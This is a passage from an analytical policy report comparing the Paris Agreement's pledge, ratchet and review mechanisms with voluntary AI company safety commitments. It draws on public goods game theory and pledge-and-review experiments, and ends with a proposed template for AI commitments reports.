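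### How much the US withdrawal matters

The progression rule applies only to countries that stay in the treaty. Under the Paris Agreement, the United States could not have submitted a weaker pledge without at least appearing to break the rule, but it could leave and have no pledge. A stricter rule might give a reluctant government more reason to leave.

US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, which the Los Angeles Times reports was far more than in any other country. According to Harlan, recent US policy changes will add 0.9 billion tonnes of emissions in 2030, about as much as Japan emits in a year. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that the US government had a statement printed in the UNEP report saying that it "does not endorse or agree with its analysis or conclusions". Public review depends on governments caring how they look to others, and the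 US government's statement showed that it did not.

The damage may not be permanent. Harlan notes that the projections assume current US policies will continue long after Trump's term, and the United States has already left and rejoined once. US emissions are still likely to fall, though more slowly than under the old policies. The outlook was hardly improving among the remaining countries either, which is more worrying for the ratchet.

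### Did the pledges or cheaper technology do the work?

Projected warming under current policies has fallen by about a degree since 2015, and people who study the Paris Agreement disagree about how much credit it deserves. UNEP calls the treaty "pivotal" and says it encouraged renewable energy technologies, policies and targets. On this view, governments that had to publish a target every five years also had to find policies to meet it, and investors took the targets as a sign of where energy markets were going.

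There is good evidence for one part of this account, that climate policies cut emissions. The 2026 report reviewed more than 220 evaluations of these policies. According to Mail & Guardian's summary, policies in the electricity sector cut emissions by 9% on average, compared with what would have happened without them, and carbon taxes and emissions trading cut them by 5 to 13%. But these evaluations measure a policy's effect on emissions and don't show whether a government adopted it because of an NDC. Some governments would have acted anyway, to clean up their air or import less fuel.

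The other explanation is that clean technology became cheap much faster than expected. Since 2015, renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as UNEP's scenarios had projected, and solar capacity seven times as fast. This growth exceeded even optimistic forecasts, and governments had not pledged it in their first NDCs. Climate Action Tracker reports that clean electricity met all of the growth in global demand in 2025. UNEP projected in 2025 that emissions in China, the largest emitter, would peak that year because renewable generation was growing faster than demand for power.

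The countries that beat their targets also fit this explanation better. Russia and Türkiye are well ahead of undemanding targets, while some countries with ambitious targets are behind. If pledges were leading governments to adopt stronger policies, most would end up near or slightly short of their targets.

The two explanations overlap, since government subsidies and purchases helped make solar panels cheap. But much of that support began before 2015, so it cannot be a result of the Paris pledges. Nobody can observe a world without the treaty, and the published projections do not separate its effect from that of falling prices.

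If the ratchet had a strong effect, the outlook should have improved most after the stocktake and the new pledges. Climate Action Tracker's projection for current policies stopped improving around 2021, before either of them. It is plausible that the first round of pledges helped by getting nearly every government to set a target and start planning, and that the later pressure to raise those targets has so far added little. The evidence that the later pressure added little is better than the evidence that the first round helped.

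### The AI summits have no ratchet

The AI summits are also held regularly, but their promises have changed subject from one summit to the next rather than building on earlier ones. The official names have changed too, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

| Summit | Who made the promises | Subject | Most demanding promise |
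| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, with others joining later | Severe risks from frontier models | Not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep its risks below thresholds it has set itself |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or the United Kingdom | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Shared principles, with no risk limit for any company or model |
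| New Delhi, February 2026 | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian companies | Data on how people use AI, and how well it works in different languages | To publish anonymised findings on usage |

The Paris summit followed up on the Seoul summit in that it was the deadline for the Seoul signatories' safety frameworks. But the governments at Paris did not ask for lower thresholds or set a date for revised frameworks, and the statement they signed was about something else.

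The New Delhi promises are much less strict than the Seoul ones. Publishing a usage report will rarely burden a company much, but the Seoul promise could require it to abandon a model after years of work. The signatories also changed. Amazon and IBM signed at Seoul but are not among the New Delhi signatories, while the four Indian companies are.

In climate terms, this is as if a country had pledged in 2020 to cut emissions by 40% and then, in 2025, pledged to publish statistics on how its citizens use electricity. The statistics might be valuable, but the second pledge would not be a progression beyond the first, and under Article 4.3 the government would still have to set a new emissions target. The companies did not have to set a new threshold at New Delhi, because neither text requires one.

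The New Delhi commitments were never meant to replace the Seoul ones, which have no expiry date. A host country has good reason to raise matters that earlier hosts neglected, and language testing matters a great deal in India. These additions make the list of promises longer, whereas a ratchet is supposed to make the promise on a given subject stricter each time.

The nearest thing to a rule for raising AI pledges over time is a line in the Seoul text that commits companies to keep improving their methods for managing risk. A company could satisfy it by running better tests while accepting more risk. The text sets no date for revising risk thresholds, and some companies have since weakened their frameworks.

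Sets of promises are hard to compare without a common unit. The White House accord of September 2026, which was not part of the summit series, is stronger than the Seoul text on outside checks but weaker on limits, so reasonable people could disagree about which is more demanding.

A ratchet for AI could still work within a single company's pledge. The invented company promises not to deploy a model if more than 20% of novices using it can complete a test on planning dangerous laboratory work. If its next pledge keeps the same test, a 15% limit would clearly be stricter, while a 30% limit would be visibly weaker and anyone could ask the company to explain it. The summit hosts could ask for this comparison at each meeting without first agreeing on a common unit of risk. They would also need to require an explanation whenever a company changed its test, since changing the test can hide a looser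 limit, just as changing the baseline can hide a weaker emissions target.

The US withdrawal suggests another precaution for assessors, which is to keep the original list of a company's promises and continue counting any that it drops. Suppose a company has made ten safety promises and broken two, so it has kept 80%. If it deletes the two broken promises from its framework, its score rises to 100%, although nothing about its models has changed.

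## What theory and experiments say about pledges without penalties

Five housemates who split their energy bill equally face a public goods problem, because each bears the full burden of saving energy but keeps only a fifth of the money saved. Economists study such problems with a simple game in which, in theory, selfish players will break any promise if there is no penalty for doing so. People in experiments contribute more than that, but usually less than they promised.

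### The public goods game

Each of n players starts with the same amount of money, e. Player i contributes cᵢ to a common pot and keeps the rest. Every player then receives m times the total contributions, including those who gave nothing:

Payoff to player i = e − cᵢ + m × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The problem arises when m is between 1/n and 1. A player who contributes one unit then gets back only m units, which is less than one, while the group as a whole gets back mn units, which is more than one.

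Suppose five players have ten units each, and m is 0.4. A contribution of one unit returns 0.4 to the giver and 5 × 0.4 = 2 to the group as a whole. For the housemates, £1 worth of effort would take £2 off the bill, or 40p off each person's share. The table shows the payoffs if each player contributes either everything or nothing.

| Number who contribute everything | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each player who gives nothing |
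| --- | --- | --- |
| Five | 20 | – |
| Four | 16 | 26 |
| One | 4 | 14 |
| None | – | 10 |

A player is 6 units better off keeping the ten units than contributing them, whatever the others do. Selfish players therefore all contribute nothing and end up with 10 units each, when they could have had 20 each by all contributing.

A pledge alone changes none of this, because the formula doesn't include promises. It matters only if the player loses something by breaking it. If that loss is s, a selfish player keeps a promise to contribute c only when s is greater than (1 − m) × c. When m is 0.4, for example, the loss must exceed 6 units to secure a promised contribution of 10. The loss could be a fine, or it could be lost votes, customers or self-respect. Shame is therefore much more likely to be enough when keeping the promise requires only a small sacrifice.

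Many people are not purely selfish. Some are what economists call conditional cooperators, who are willing to contribute if they expect others to do the same. A pledge can influence them even without a penalty, because it gives them a reason to expect others to contribute.

### A laboratory version of the Paris review

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this with 195 students in Germany, who played in groups of five. Each student had five poker chips worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each player €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20, which represented a climate catastrophe. Above 50, each chip reduced the probability of this loss by two percentage points.

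Each group had only 25 cheap chips, so it needed expensive ones to avoid the catastrophe. Above 50 chips, an expensive chip cost its owner €1 and returned an average of €0.45 to the owner and €2.25 to the group. That is close to the trade-off in the example above.

The players first chose a group target, then announced individual pledges, and then contributed in two rounds. They were free to ignore the target and the pledges. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another on the German school scale and saw the average grades. Depending on the version, this happened before the first round, between the two rounds or after the second. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

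In every version, average pledges fell short of the target and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Review raised targets and pledges more than contributions. When the grading came before or after the contributions, players proposed group targets about 13 chips higher than without review, and higher targets led to higher pledges. Grading at the end raised contributions the most, by 19%, and reduced the average probability of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. This difference was not statistically significant by the usual standards (P = 0.112), but with only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

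The grades also show why the timing of a review matters. Before anyone had contributed, players gave better grades to those who pledged more. After the final round, they gave worse grades to those who had pledged more than others but contributed the same amount. An AI summit resembles the first case, because governments and journalists assess a company's promise on the day it is made. A review after the company has released its next model would give it less reason to overpromise.

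High pledges were necessary for high contributions but did not guarantee them. The 11 most successful groups had almost no free riders, whom Barrett and Dannenberg define as players who gave five chips or fewer in the first round. The six least successful groups averaged 1.66 free riders. When players saw someone else free riding, they gave less in the second round.

Barrett and Dannenberg argue that governments should combine pledge and review with other measures, since the review did little to change free riders' behavior. They also point out that real pledges are harder to compare than the chips used in the experiment, and that more than five countries must cooperate. But shame may affect governments and AI companies more than it affected the players, who were anonymous and had no long-term reputation to protect, because governments and companies deal with the same critics for years.

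### Individual promises and a common minimum

The form of a promise may matter as much as the review. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, had groups of four players negotiate before contributing to a public good. The players differed in their starting money and in how much they gained from the public good. Anyone could stay out of the negotiations, and the groups used one of three procedures:

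- **Individual commitments:** Each player decided only what to promise personally, as countries do under the Paris Agreement.
- **A detailed common plan:** The players had to agree unanimously on a list of contributions tailored to each of them, which Schmidt and Ockenfels compare to what governments attempted at Kyoto.
- **A common minimum:** Each player proposed a minimum contribution for everyone, and the lowest proposal applied to all participants.

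In some sessions the players had to keep their commitments, and in others they could break them freely. The table gives averages for all players as percentages of the contribution that would have been best for the group.

| Procedure | Promised, not enforced | Contributed, not enforced | Contributed, enforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual commitments | 65% | 34% | 45% |
| Detailed common plan | 25% | 34% | 48% |
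| Common minimum | 78% | 52% | 83% |

Players who made individual commitments promised 65% when they could break their promises and only 40% when they could not, but they contributed more when promises were enforced. A large voluntary pledge may therefore be a sign that the pledge is easy to break, and a government that makes pledges binding should expect companies to promise less.

The common minimum works well because it changes a selfish player's incentives. In the five-player example, a player who individually promises to give one more unit gives up 1 and gets back 0.4. If an enforced minimum rises by one unit, the player still gives up 1 but gets back 5 × 0.4 = 2, because everyone else gives more too. Without enforcement, this incentive disappears because each player can agree to a high minimum and then ignore it. Even so, players with an unenforced common minimum contributed more than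 those with enforced individual commitments.

Disagreement about who should give how much hindered the detailed plan. With enforcement, only 43% of negotiations over it produced a deal. When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four players the same money and benefits, equal shares became the obvious solution, and the detailed plan did as well as the common minimum.

One reluctant party can spoil a common minimum by proposing almost nothing. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge that this would happen with 192 countries and suggest that a small club of major economies start with a minimum carbon price. It helps that there are few frontier AI companies. They have no equivalent of a carbon price, but they could agree on a common procedure, such as giving outside evaluators the same access to every new model for at least four weeks before release.

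### When wider participation is worth weaker pledges

A stricter agreement may drive some parties away. The economist Bård Harstad has modelled this trade-off in several papers. *A Theory of Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2022) analyses negotiations in which each party proposes only its own contribution and all parties must then approve the full set of pledges. If any party rejects the set, they all face a delay, and nobody knows exactly how much delay the others will tolerate.

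In the standard theory of bargaining, the parties choose the contributions that maximise the product of everyone's gains from the agreement, with equal weight on each party. In Harstad's model, each party chooses the pledge that maximises a weighted product. If every other party has the same weight w, that product is:

(own gain) × (second party's gain)ʷ × (third party's gain)ʷ × …

The weight each party gives to the others' interests is w. If w is 0, each party considers only itself, and if w is 1, the result matches standard bargaining. A party gives weight to the others because they might reject a set of pledges they find too weak. It gives them more weight when it is less sure how much delay they will tolerate, because a larger pledge makes rejection less likely.

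In the five-player game, if all the players' gains are equal, a player wants to pledge more only when 0.4 + 4 × 0.4 × w is greater than 1, where w is how much the player values someone else's gain relative to an equal personal gain. So w must exceed 0.375. If there is too little uncertainty for w to be that high, everyone pledges nothing. Harstad finds that pledge and review is generally inefficient because the weights differ from one pledge to the next.

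This pressure depends on parties being able to reject one another's pledges. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments have no vote on one another's risk thresholds, so any of them can set a weak threshold without delaying an agreement.

Such pledges can still achieve more than a stricter system if enough parties join. In the simplest case, participation must grow by a larger factor than the average effort shrinks. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2018) describes the Kyoto Protocol as deep but narrow and the Paris Agreement as broad but shallow. Countries with about a quarter of global emissions accepted Kyoto targets averaging 5%, which is 1.25% of the global total if every country cuts by the average. Countries with 95% of emissions had submitted plans by the end of the Paris conference, so an average cut of just over 1.3% would have matched Kyoto.

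This calculation favors Paris because it doesn't exclude cuts that countries would have made anyway. It also holds participation fixed, whereas in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2023), the choice of procedure affects both participation and investment in technology.

Reserving benefits for members can ease the trade-off between strictness and participation. Harstad gives the example of linking trade to climate policy, which he argues may be valuable mainly because it lets a coalition adopt a more demanding procedure without losing too many members. For AI, a government could buy only from companies that accept strict outside testing.

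### Where naming and shaming works

The Paris Agreement relies on criticism to discourage countries from breaking their pledges. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, measured how foreign criticism affects voters. In their first experiment, they asked 2,884 American adults to imagine that the United States had joined the treaty and pledged to cut emissions by 25%. Each respondent read that the government had passed no new laws, passed laws that cut emissions by 5%, or kept the pledge in full. Half also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

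| What the government did | Approval without shaming | Approval with shaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Criticism lowered approval most for a government that had made a small cut and wanted credit for it. Without criticism, keeping the whole pledge earned only nine points more approval than a 5% cut. When other countries criticised only broken pledges, the difference rose to about 30 points. Criticism lowered approval of the 5% cut by 24 points among Democrats and 15 points among Republicans.

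When the government apologised by admitting that its critics were right and promising to do more, the 22-point loss shrank to eight points. Defiance made little difference. Tingley and Tomz could not tell how long an apology would keep working if the government then did nothing. Their respondents also had to read the criticism, while many real voters would never hear of it.

Dannenberg, Lumkowsky, Carlton and Victor (2023) instead surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientists involved in climate negotiations, according to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*. 77% supported using the treaty's reports to compare countries' efforts, and 57% expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect on their own country's climate policy. Those who expected the largest effect tended to come from democracies with good institutions, strong public concern about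 climate change and ambitious pledges. So shaming seems to work best on governments that already want to act. It can still be useful, since even these governments may be tempted to delay when energy prices rise.

These answers are the expectations of people who work within the system and may overrate it. The respondents wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the UN to do the shaming. But Carlton notes that such organisations try to keep countries cooperating and rarely criticise them, and that campaign groups and the media shame countries more effectively.

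In a related survey, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) asked experts whether countries would keep their pledges. UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?* reports that the experts rated Europe's pledges as both the most ambitious and the most credible, and the United States' and Brazil's as the least credible. In Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility*, members of the research team write that they measured ambition relative to each country's economic strength. They found that good institutions explained credibility better than a country's economic position, and saw no sign that governments were making bold pledges they did not intend to keep.

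Other evidence makes this conclusion less secure. The European Union is not among the six G20 members that UNEP now expects to meet their 2030 targets under current policies. Policymakers and experts interviewed for *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges* described concern for credibility as a reason to pledge less. Both findings could be true, because a capable government may make bolder pledges than others yet still set a lower target than it otherwise would, to be sure of meeting it. The low US rating also partly reflects the survey's timing. Respondents finished it in 2020, during the first Trump administration, according to Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*

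### Who can impose a cost on an AI company

A government that loses approval may lose an election, but an AI company has no voters. Criticism matters to the company only if it reaches people who can hurt it in other ways, such as staff, customers or investors. The climate studies did not test how these groups respond, so predicting their reactions is partly a matter of judgment.

Staff may be the best-informed audience because they can see whether the company ran the tests it promised. Experienced researchers are also hard to replace if they leave. But many staff have shares that gain value when the company grows, and confidentiality rules can keep them from telling outsiders what they know.

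Business customers can demand an audit in their contracts. They have a strong interest in reliable products and data protection, but less interest in whether a model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, because most victims would not be customers. Investors could push for more caution or less, since a delayed release costs them revenue but a disaster could bring lawsuits or a ban.

Governments can penalize companies much more heavily through purchasing decisions, fines and new laws, but they may choose not to, as with the White House accord. Taebi and Safari (2017) argue in *On Effectiveness and Legitimacy of 'Shaming' as a Strategy* that shaming multinational companies over climate change could work better if governments prompted more of them to accept voluntary emissions cuts. Critics of an AI company likewise have a stronger case when they can point to a specific promise it made.

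The experiment with American voters suggests that critics should concentrate on companies that keep part of a promise. A company that publishes a safety framework but skips the hardest test has some goodwill to lose. An apology and a promise to do better may restore much of that goodwill, so critics need to check later whether the company followed through.

Compliance also depends on how much a company must give up to keep its promise. Mild embarrassment may be enough to persuade a company to publish a usage report, but a week of bad press is unlikely to outweigh the billions of dollars in revenue it could lose by withholding a finished model.

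### The embedded-evaluator pledges of September 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged that his company would match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Elon Musk's post, "Dario is right", did not commit xAI to anything.

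This is how a conditional cooperator behaves. Anthropic moved first on a step it could take alone, and OpenAI followed. A company that slows development loses much more if its competitors do not slow down, so it makes sense that Amodei left slowing down to coordination. Anthropic had already dropped a promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

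The two companies' promises are still individual commitments. Anthropic could give its evaluators access to unreleased models and let them publish what they find, while OpenAI could restrict its evaluators to finished models and confidential reports. To set a common minimum, the companies would have to agree on what evaluators may see, when they may see it and what they may tell the public.

The White House accord followed 17 days later, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies. Its promise is weaker than the two companies' earlier one because it does not require the outside auditor or evaluator to be embedded in the company. By Harstad's reasoning, the wider participation could justify the weaker promise if the four additional companies accept outside checks they would otherwise have refused, but not if Anthropic and OpenAI treat the accord as a replacement for what they had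 already promised.

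## Reporting and expert review under the Paris Agreement, and an AI version

Anthropic and OpenAI left open what their embedded evaluators may see and publish. Governments faced similar questions about their climate records and answered them with the enhanced transparency framework. They agreed on most of it in 2018 and finished the details in 2021. Its first round is far enough along to show how governments behave when outsiders check their figures.

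### One report, step by step

Each party to the Paris Agreement must file a biennial transparency report. Suppose country A files one in December 2032, three years before the deadline for its pledge to cut emissions from 200 million tonnes in 2015 to 120 million in 2035. The core of the report is the emissions inventory, an estimate of the country's emissions by source and by gas. The inventory may end two years before the filing date, and country A's ends in 2030, when it emitted 150 million tonnes. With a steady decline towards the target, it would have emitted 140 million that year. According to C2ES, the reports also cover climate policies, adaptation, and the money and technology a country has given or received.

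The inventory figures go into common reporting tables, which have the same rows and columns for every country. A government that does not report a figure enters a code giving the reason, for example that the activity does not occur in the country, that nobody has estimated the emissions, or that the figure is confidential. Readers can therefore see the gaps, and AI companies could copy this feature more easily than almost anything else in the system.

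A team of experts then reviews the report. Governments nominate the experts and the UNFCCC secretariat coordinates them. Transparency Partnership's *Technical Expert Review* (2026) lists four formats: centralised, in-country, desk and simplified. Experts spent five days in Bonn in March 2026 on Lebanon's report and five days in Sofia the following week on Bulgaria's, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* for each country. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Technical reviews advance climate transparency, reporting capacity* reports that 225 experts carried out 29 reviews in the first half of 2025, or nearly eight per review.

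Reviewers can ask for the data and methods behind a figure. Icmeli's *Transparency Outlook* lists their main tasks, including checking that the information is consistent, considering progress towards the NDC and identifying improvements. In country A's case, they might notice that the government used incomplete data on landfill methane in 2030 and so left out 5 million tonnes. They would recommend a correction, which would put country A 15 million tonnes behind a steady decline rather than 10 million.

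The rules also bar reviewers from making political judgments and from reviewing whether a country's NDC, domestic policies or support for other countries is adequate. The team can therefore tell country A that its figure for 2030 is wrong, but not that a 40% cut is too small or that its carbon tax is too low to achieve it.

Other governments question country A next, in a session called the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress. They send written questions in advance, and the country then presents and answers more questions in person. At the June 2026 session, 25 parties submitted 148 questions to the 37 countries presenting, an average of four per country, according to UN Climate Change's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). About half the questions concerned NDCs and policies to cut emissions. Failing to report does not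 exempt a country from the session, because the secretariat will arrange for a party to take part if its report is more than 12 months late, according to UNFCCC's *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement* (2026).

### A committee that cannot punish

Article 15 of the treaty sets up a committee to promote compliance. The committee opens a case when a country fails to submit an NDC or a mandatory report, or skips the questioning session. It may also take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a country's reports, but only if that country consents. Country A could therefore refuse to let the committee consider the missing landfill methane. The committee can talk to a government, help it find support and recommend a plan of action, but it cannot impose a penalty.

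The compliance committee has spent most of its time on late NDCs. C2ES's *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation”* (2026) reports that the committee contacted 171 parties about missing NDCs in 2025, and that 45 still had not submitted one by the summer of 2026. C2ES gives the committee much of the credit for the submissions. Some of those governments would surely have submitted anyway, because they were only late and had two climate conferences to prepare for. The reminders took little effort and may have helped, but nobody has compared these countries with similar ones that received no letter.

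The committee has been much more hesitant about publicity, even though the system relies on embarrassment. By July 2026, 12 parties had missed an NDC or a report and had answered none of the committee's letters. According to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), the members disagreed about whether to name these parties and postponed the decision, as they had at the previous meeting.

### Flexibility for developing countries

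Earlier UN rules required much more reporting from rich countries than from poor ones. The Paris rules apply to every country, but a developing country may use a weaker version of some of them if it lacks the capacity to meet them in full. For example, it may report on three greenhouse gases instead of seven, or file an inventory that is three years old instead of two. It has to name each provision it uses, explain what prevents it from meeting the full rule, and estimate when it will. The least developed countries and small island states can choose whether to file.

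In an early count, 47 of 66 developing countries used this option, according to VTC News' *COP30 đánh dấu bước tiến lớn trong minh bạch khí hậu*. Reviewers may not question whether a country needs the flexibility, and Kustova and colleagues point out that nobody monitors whether the country fixes the problem afterwards.

Governments often do lack capacity. In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), many described relying on a handful of trained staff and on foreign consultants, who compiled inventories and modelled future emissions. Much of the knowledge is lost when the consultants leave. One group of countries also found that its NDC targets and its inventories used different methods and baselines, which makes progress hard to measure. Money helps with some of this. The Global Environment Facility, a fund that pays for environmental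 projects in developing countries, had supported 163 reports in 111 countries by June 2025, according to allAfrica's *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability At Sb62*.

### How the first round went

The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. Many governments missed the deadline, but most eventually filed.

| Date | Parties that had filed | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
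| Deadline, end of 2024 | About 90 | Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency* |
| 27 February 2025 | 105 | Pingault and Martius (2025), in *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* |
| Before the November 2025 climate conference | 109 | VTC News |
| October 2026 | 138 | Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* |
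| November 2026 | 140 | UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) |

The last figure comes from a draft decision for COP31, the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye. Governments never adopted the draft, but Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) shows that they disagreed about fossil fuels and finance, which gives no reason to doubt the count.

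These totals include countries that didn't have to file. By July 2026, a year and a half after the deadline, 105 of the 119 parties that had to file (88%) had submitted everything required. Coverage by emissions is also good, at about 85% of the global total according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026).

According to VTC News, the reports filed by late 2025 showed 50 countries making early progress towards their 2030 targets, but also showed that the combined emissions of 81 reporting countries rose by 15.6% between 2005 and 2021. Governments will apparently publish unflattering figures about themselves when the rules specify which figures they must report.

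The review stage has fallen behind. By November 2026, experts had completed 112 reviews, and 28 reports still awaited review. Only 80 of the treaty's 194 parties had been through the questioning session, and the next round is not due to start until the end of 2027. Second reports are due on 31 December 2026, so some governments will write theirs without any comments on their first. Money is one constraint, since the secretariat has relied on extra contributions from governments to pay for reviews, as EnviroNews Nigeria reports.

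A few countries have already filed their second biennial transparency reports. Kazakhstan filed its report on 5 November 2026, and lifenews.kz's *Казахстан вошёл в число первых трёх стран, представивших второй Двухгодичный доклад* (2026) says that only Colombia and Türkiye filed earlier. Many industrialised countries had submitted their inventories in the spring, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026).

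The Center for Global Sustainability, a research centre at the University of Maryland, called the first round "a solid start" and found the expert reviews constructive. Its main criticism is that governments and campaigners gave the public stage far less attention than the system's designers had expected. This is a serious problem because the system has no penalties.

The committee has also made little use of the reviews. In July 2026 it had 43 final review reports to consider, but its members were still working out what makes an inconsistency significant and persistent. Until they agree on criteria, the committee has no settled basis for opening a case over such an inconsistency.

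The clearest benefits so far are inside governments. Many governments told the UNFCCC that preparing a report had improved how their ministries coordinate and how they track their NDCs. These benefits are self-reported, and some governments described them in documents where they also asked for more funding. The claim is still believable, because an official who has to fill in a table every two years needs someone in the energy ministry to supply the numbers.

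### Should reviewers judge the pledge itself?

Weikmans, van Asselt and Roberts, who study climate policy, argue that the Paris Agreement's reporting and review framework is unlikely to make pledges stronger, largely because reviewers may not assess whether a pledge is adequate. A government can set a weak target, report on it perfectly and receive an excellent review. The review might even help such a government, since few readers will notice that the experts checked only the reporting.

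The usual reply is that governments would never have accepted reviewers with the power to judge their pledges. Kustova and colleagues describe the Paris design as a deliberate trade-off in which flexibility kept countries in the system but often made it less effective. Countries have taken part, including China, which had much lighter reporting duties under the older rules but presented its report and took questions from other governments in June 2026. China's government seems very unlikely to agree to let foreign experts grade its target.

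Nobody knows how much a stricter review would have reduced participation. The United States left even though reviewers could not criticise its pledge, and 14 parties failed to file complete reports for a review that could not have embarrassed them much. The limit on what reviewers could criticise probably mattered most to a few large countries during the negotiations.

Independent groups also cover some of what the official review leaves out. Climate Action Tracker judges whether countries' targets are strong enough, and it can do so more reliably when governments publish figures in a common format. It is sensible for the official reviewers, whom governments have to accept, to establish the facts and for independent groups to assess them, but this works only if the official review publishes enough facts.

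### What AI companies already report

The closest AI counterpart to the biennial report is the reporting framework for the G7's voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The G7 governments agreed on the code in 2023, under Japan's presidency, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched the framework in February 2025.

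Organisations that take part answer a questionnaire in seven parts. It asks how they:

- identify and evaluate risks;
- manage those risks and keep their systems secure;
- report publicly on their advanced models;
- govern themselves and handle incidents;
- help people recognise AI-generated content;
- invest in safety research;
- direct AI towards wider public benefits.

Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. The OECD publishes the answers on its website but does not verify them.

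The common questions make it easier to compare how companies describe their procedures. But the answers are mostly prose, with no equivalent of the emissions inventory. A company can answer the question about how it evaluates risks by describing its testing programme, without giving a result for any model. A similar report from country A would explain how its statisticians estimate emissions but omit the figure of 150 million tonnes.

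The results appear instead in system cards, which are documents that companies publish at or near a new model's release. A system card typically describes how the company tested the model for dangerous capabilities, what it found and which safeguards it added. Some run to more than a hundred pages and include findings from outside testers. Readers also get this information when it is most useful, whereas the data in climate inventories are about two years old.

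The weakness of system cards is that the company chooses the contents. It can drop a test from one card to the next without explanation, and a reader who wants to follow one risk across several models has to piece the figures together from documents with different formats. The company also decides which models need a card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. A national emissions inventory would be much less useful if the government could leave out a power station it considered unimportant.

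### A template for an AI commitments report

Companies could produce something like a biennial transparency report with little new material. They already have prose answers and system cards, so they would mainly need to add a fixed table, a complete list of models and someone to check both. Some laws now require parts of this, but companies could also do it voluntarily under the summit commitments.

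| Under the Paris Agreement | In an AI commitments report | Who would do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biennial transparency report | A yearly report, with an update for each major release | The company |
| Emissions inventory | A list of all models above an agreed amount of training compute, including those only employees use | The company |
| Common reporting tables | One table of test results, with codes for missing entries | Summit hosts design it and the company fills it in |
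| Expert review | A week at the company's offices every year | Staff from government AI institutes and independent testing groups |
| Questioning session | A public session at each AI summit | Governments, researchers and journalists |
| Flexibility | Fewer tests for small developers, with a reason and an end date | The company applies and the reviewers decide |
| Article 15 committee | A public list of late reports | Whoever runs the process between summits |

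Three of these entries depart from the Paris model on purpose. Outsiders can ask questions, because the climate sessions have drawn so little attention. Reviewers decide who gets flexibility, because otherwise a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could claim it for lack of staff. The list of late companies should appear automatically, say 60 days after the deadline, so that no committee has to vote on whether to name them.

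The next table fills in the invented company's first report, for 2027. The company promised not to deploy a model if novices using it scored above 20% on the company's laboratory-planning test.

| Entry | What the company publishes | What only reviewers see | What reviewers can verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pledge | The 20% limit, unchanged since January | Nothing | The wording matches the original |
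| Models | Models 1 and 2, both released; Model 3, for employees only | What Model 3 is for and when it may be released | The list matches records of large training runs |
| Test results | Model 1: 14%; Model 2: 19%, give or take 3 points; Model 3: "not tested" | The test questions and each participant's score | The averages are correct, and the company tested the version it released |
| Safeguards | The types used, and how often testers got past them | The methods that worked | A sample of the attacks gives similar results |
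| Release decisions | Dates of each test and release, and who approved it | Minutes and written objections | The company had the results before it released the model |
| Planned improvements | A date for testing Model 3 | Nothing | Next year's reviewers can see whether it happened |

Suppose the reviewers find that the company tested Model 2 six weeks before its release and then trained it further. The 19% would then come from a version that the public never used. The reviewers would recommend a new test, just as the climate experts would tell country A to correct its landfill figure, and the company would have to publish the recommendation.

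Reviewers would also notice that, given the margin of error, Model 2's true score could be anywhere from 16% to 22%, so the company may have broken its promise without knowing it. The pledge doesn't state whether the average or the top of the range has to stay below 20%. Under limits like those in the Paris rules, reviewers could point out this ambiguity but could not say that 20% is too high. An AI review should at least let them say whether the test is good enough to show that a model stayed under the limit. This is a technical judgment that leaves the company free to choose its own number.

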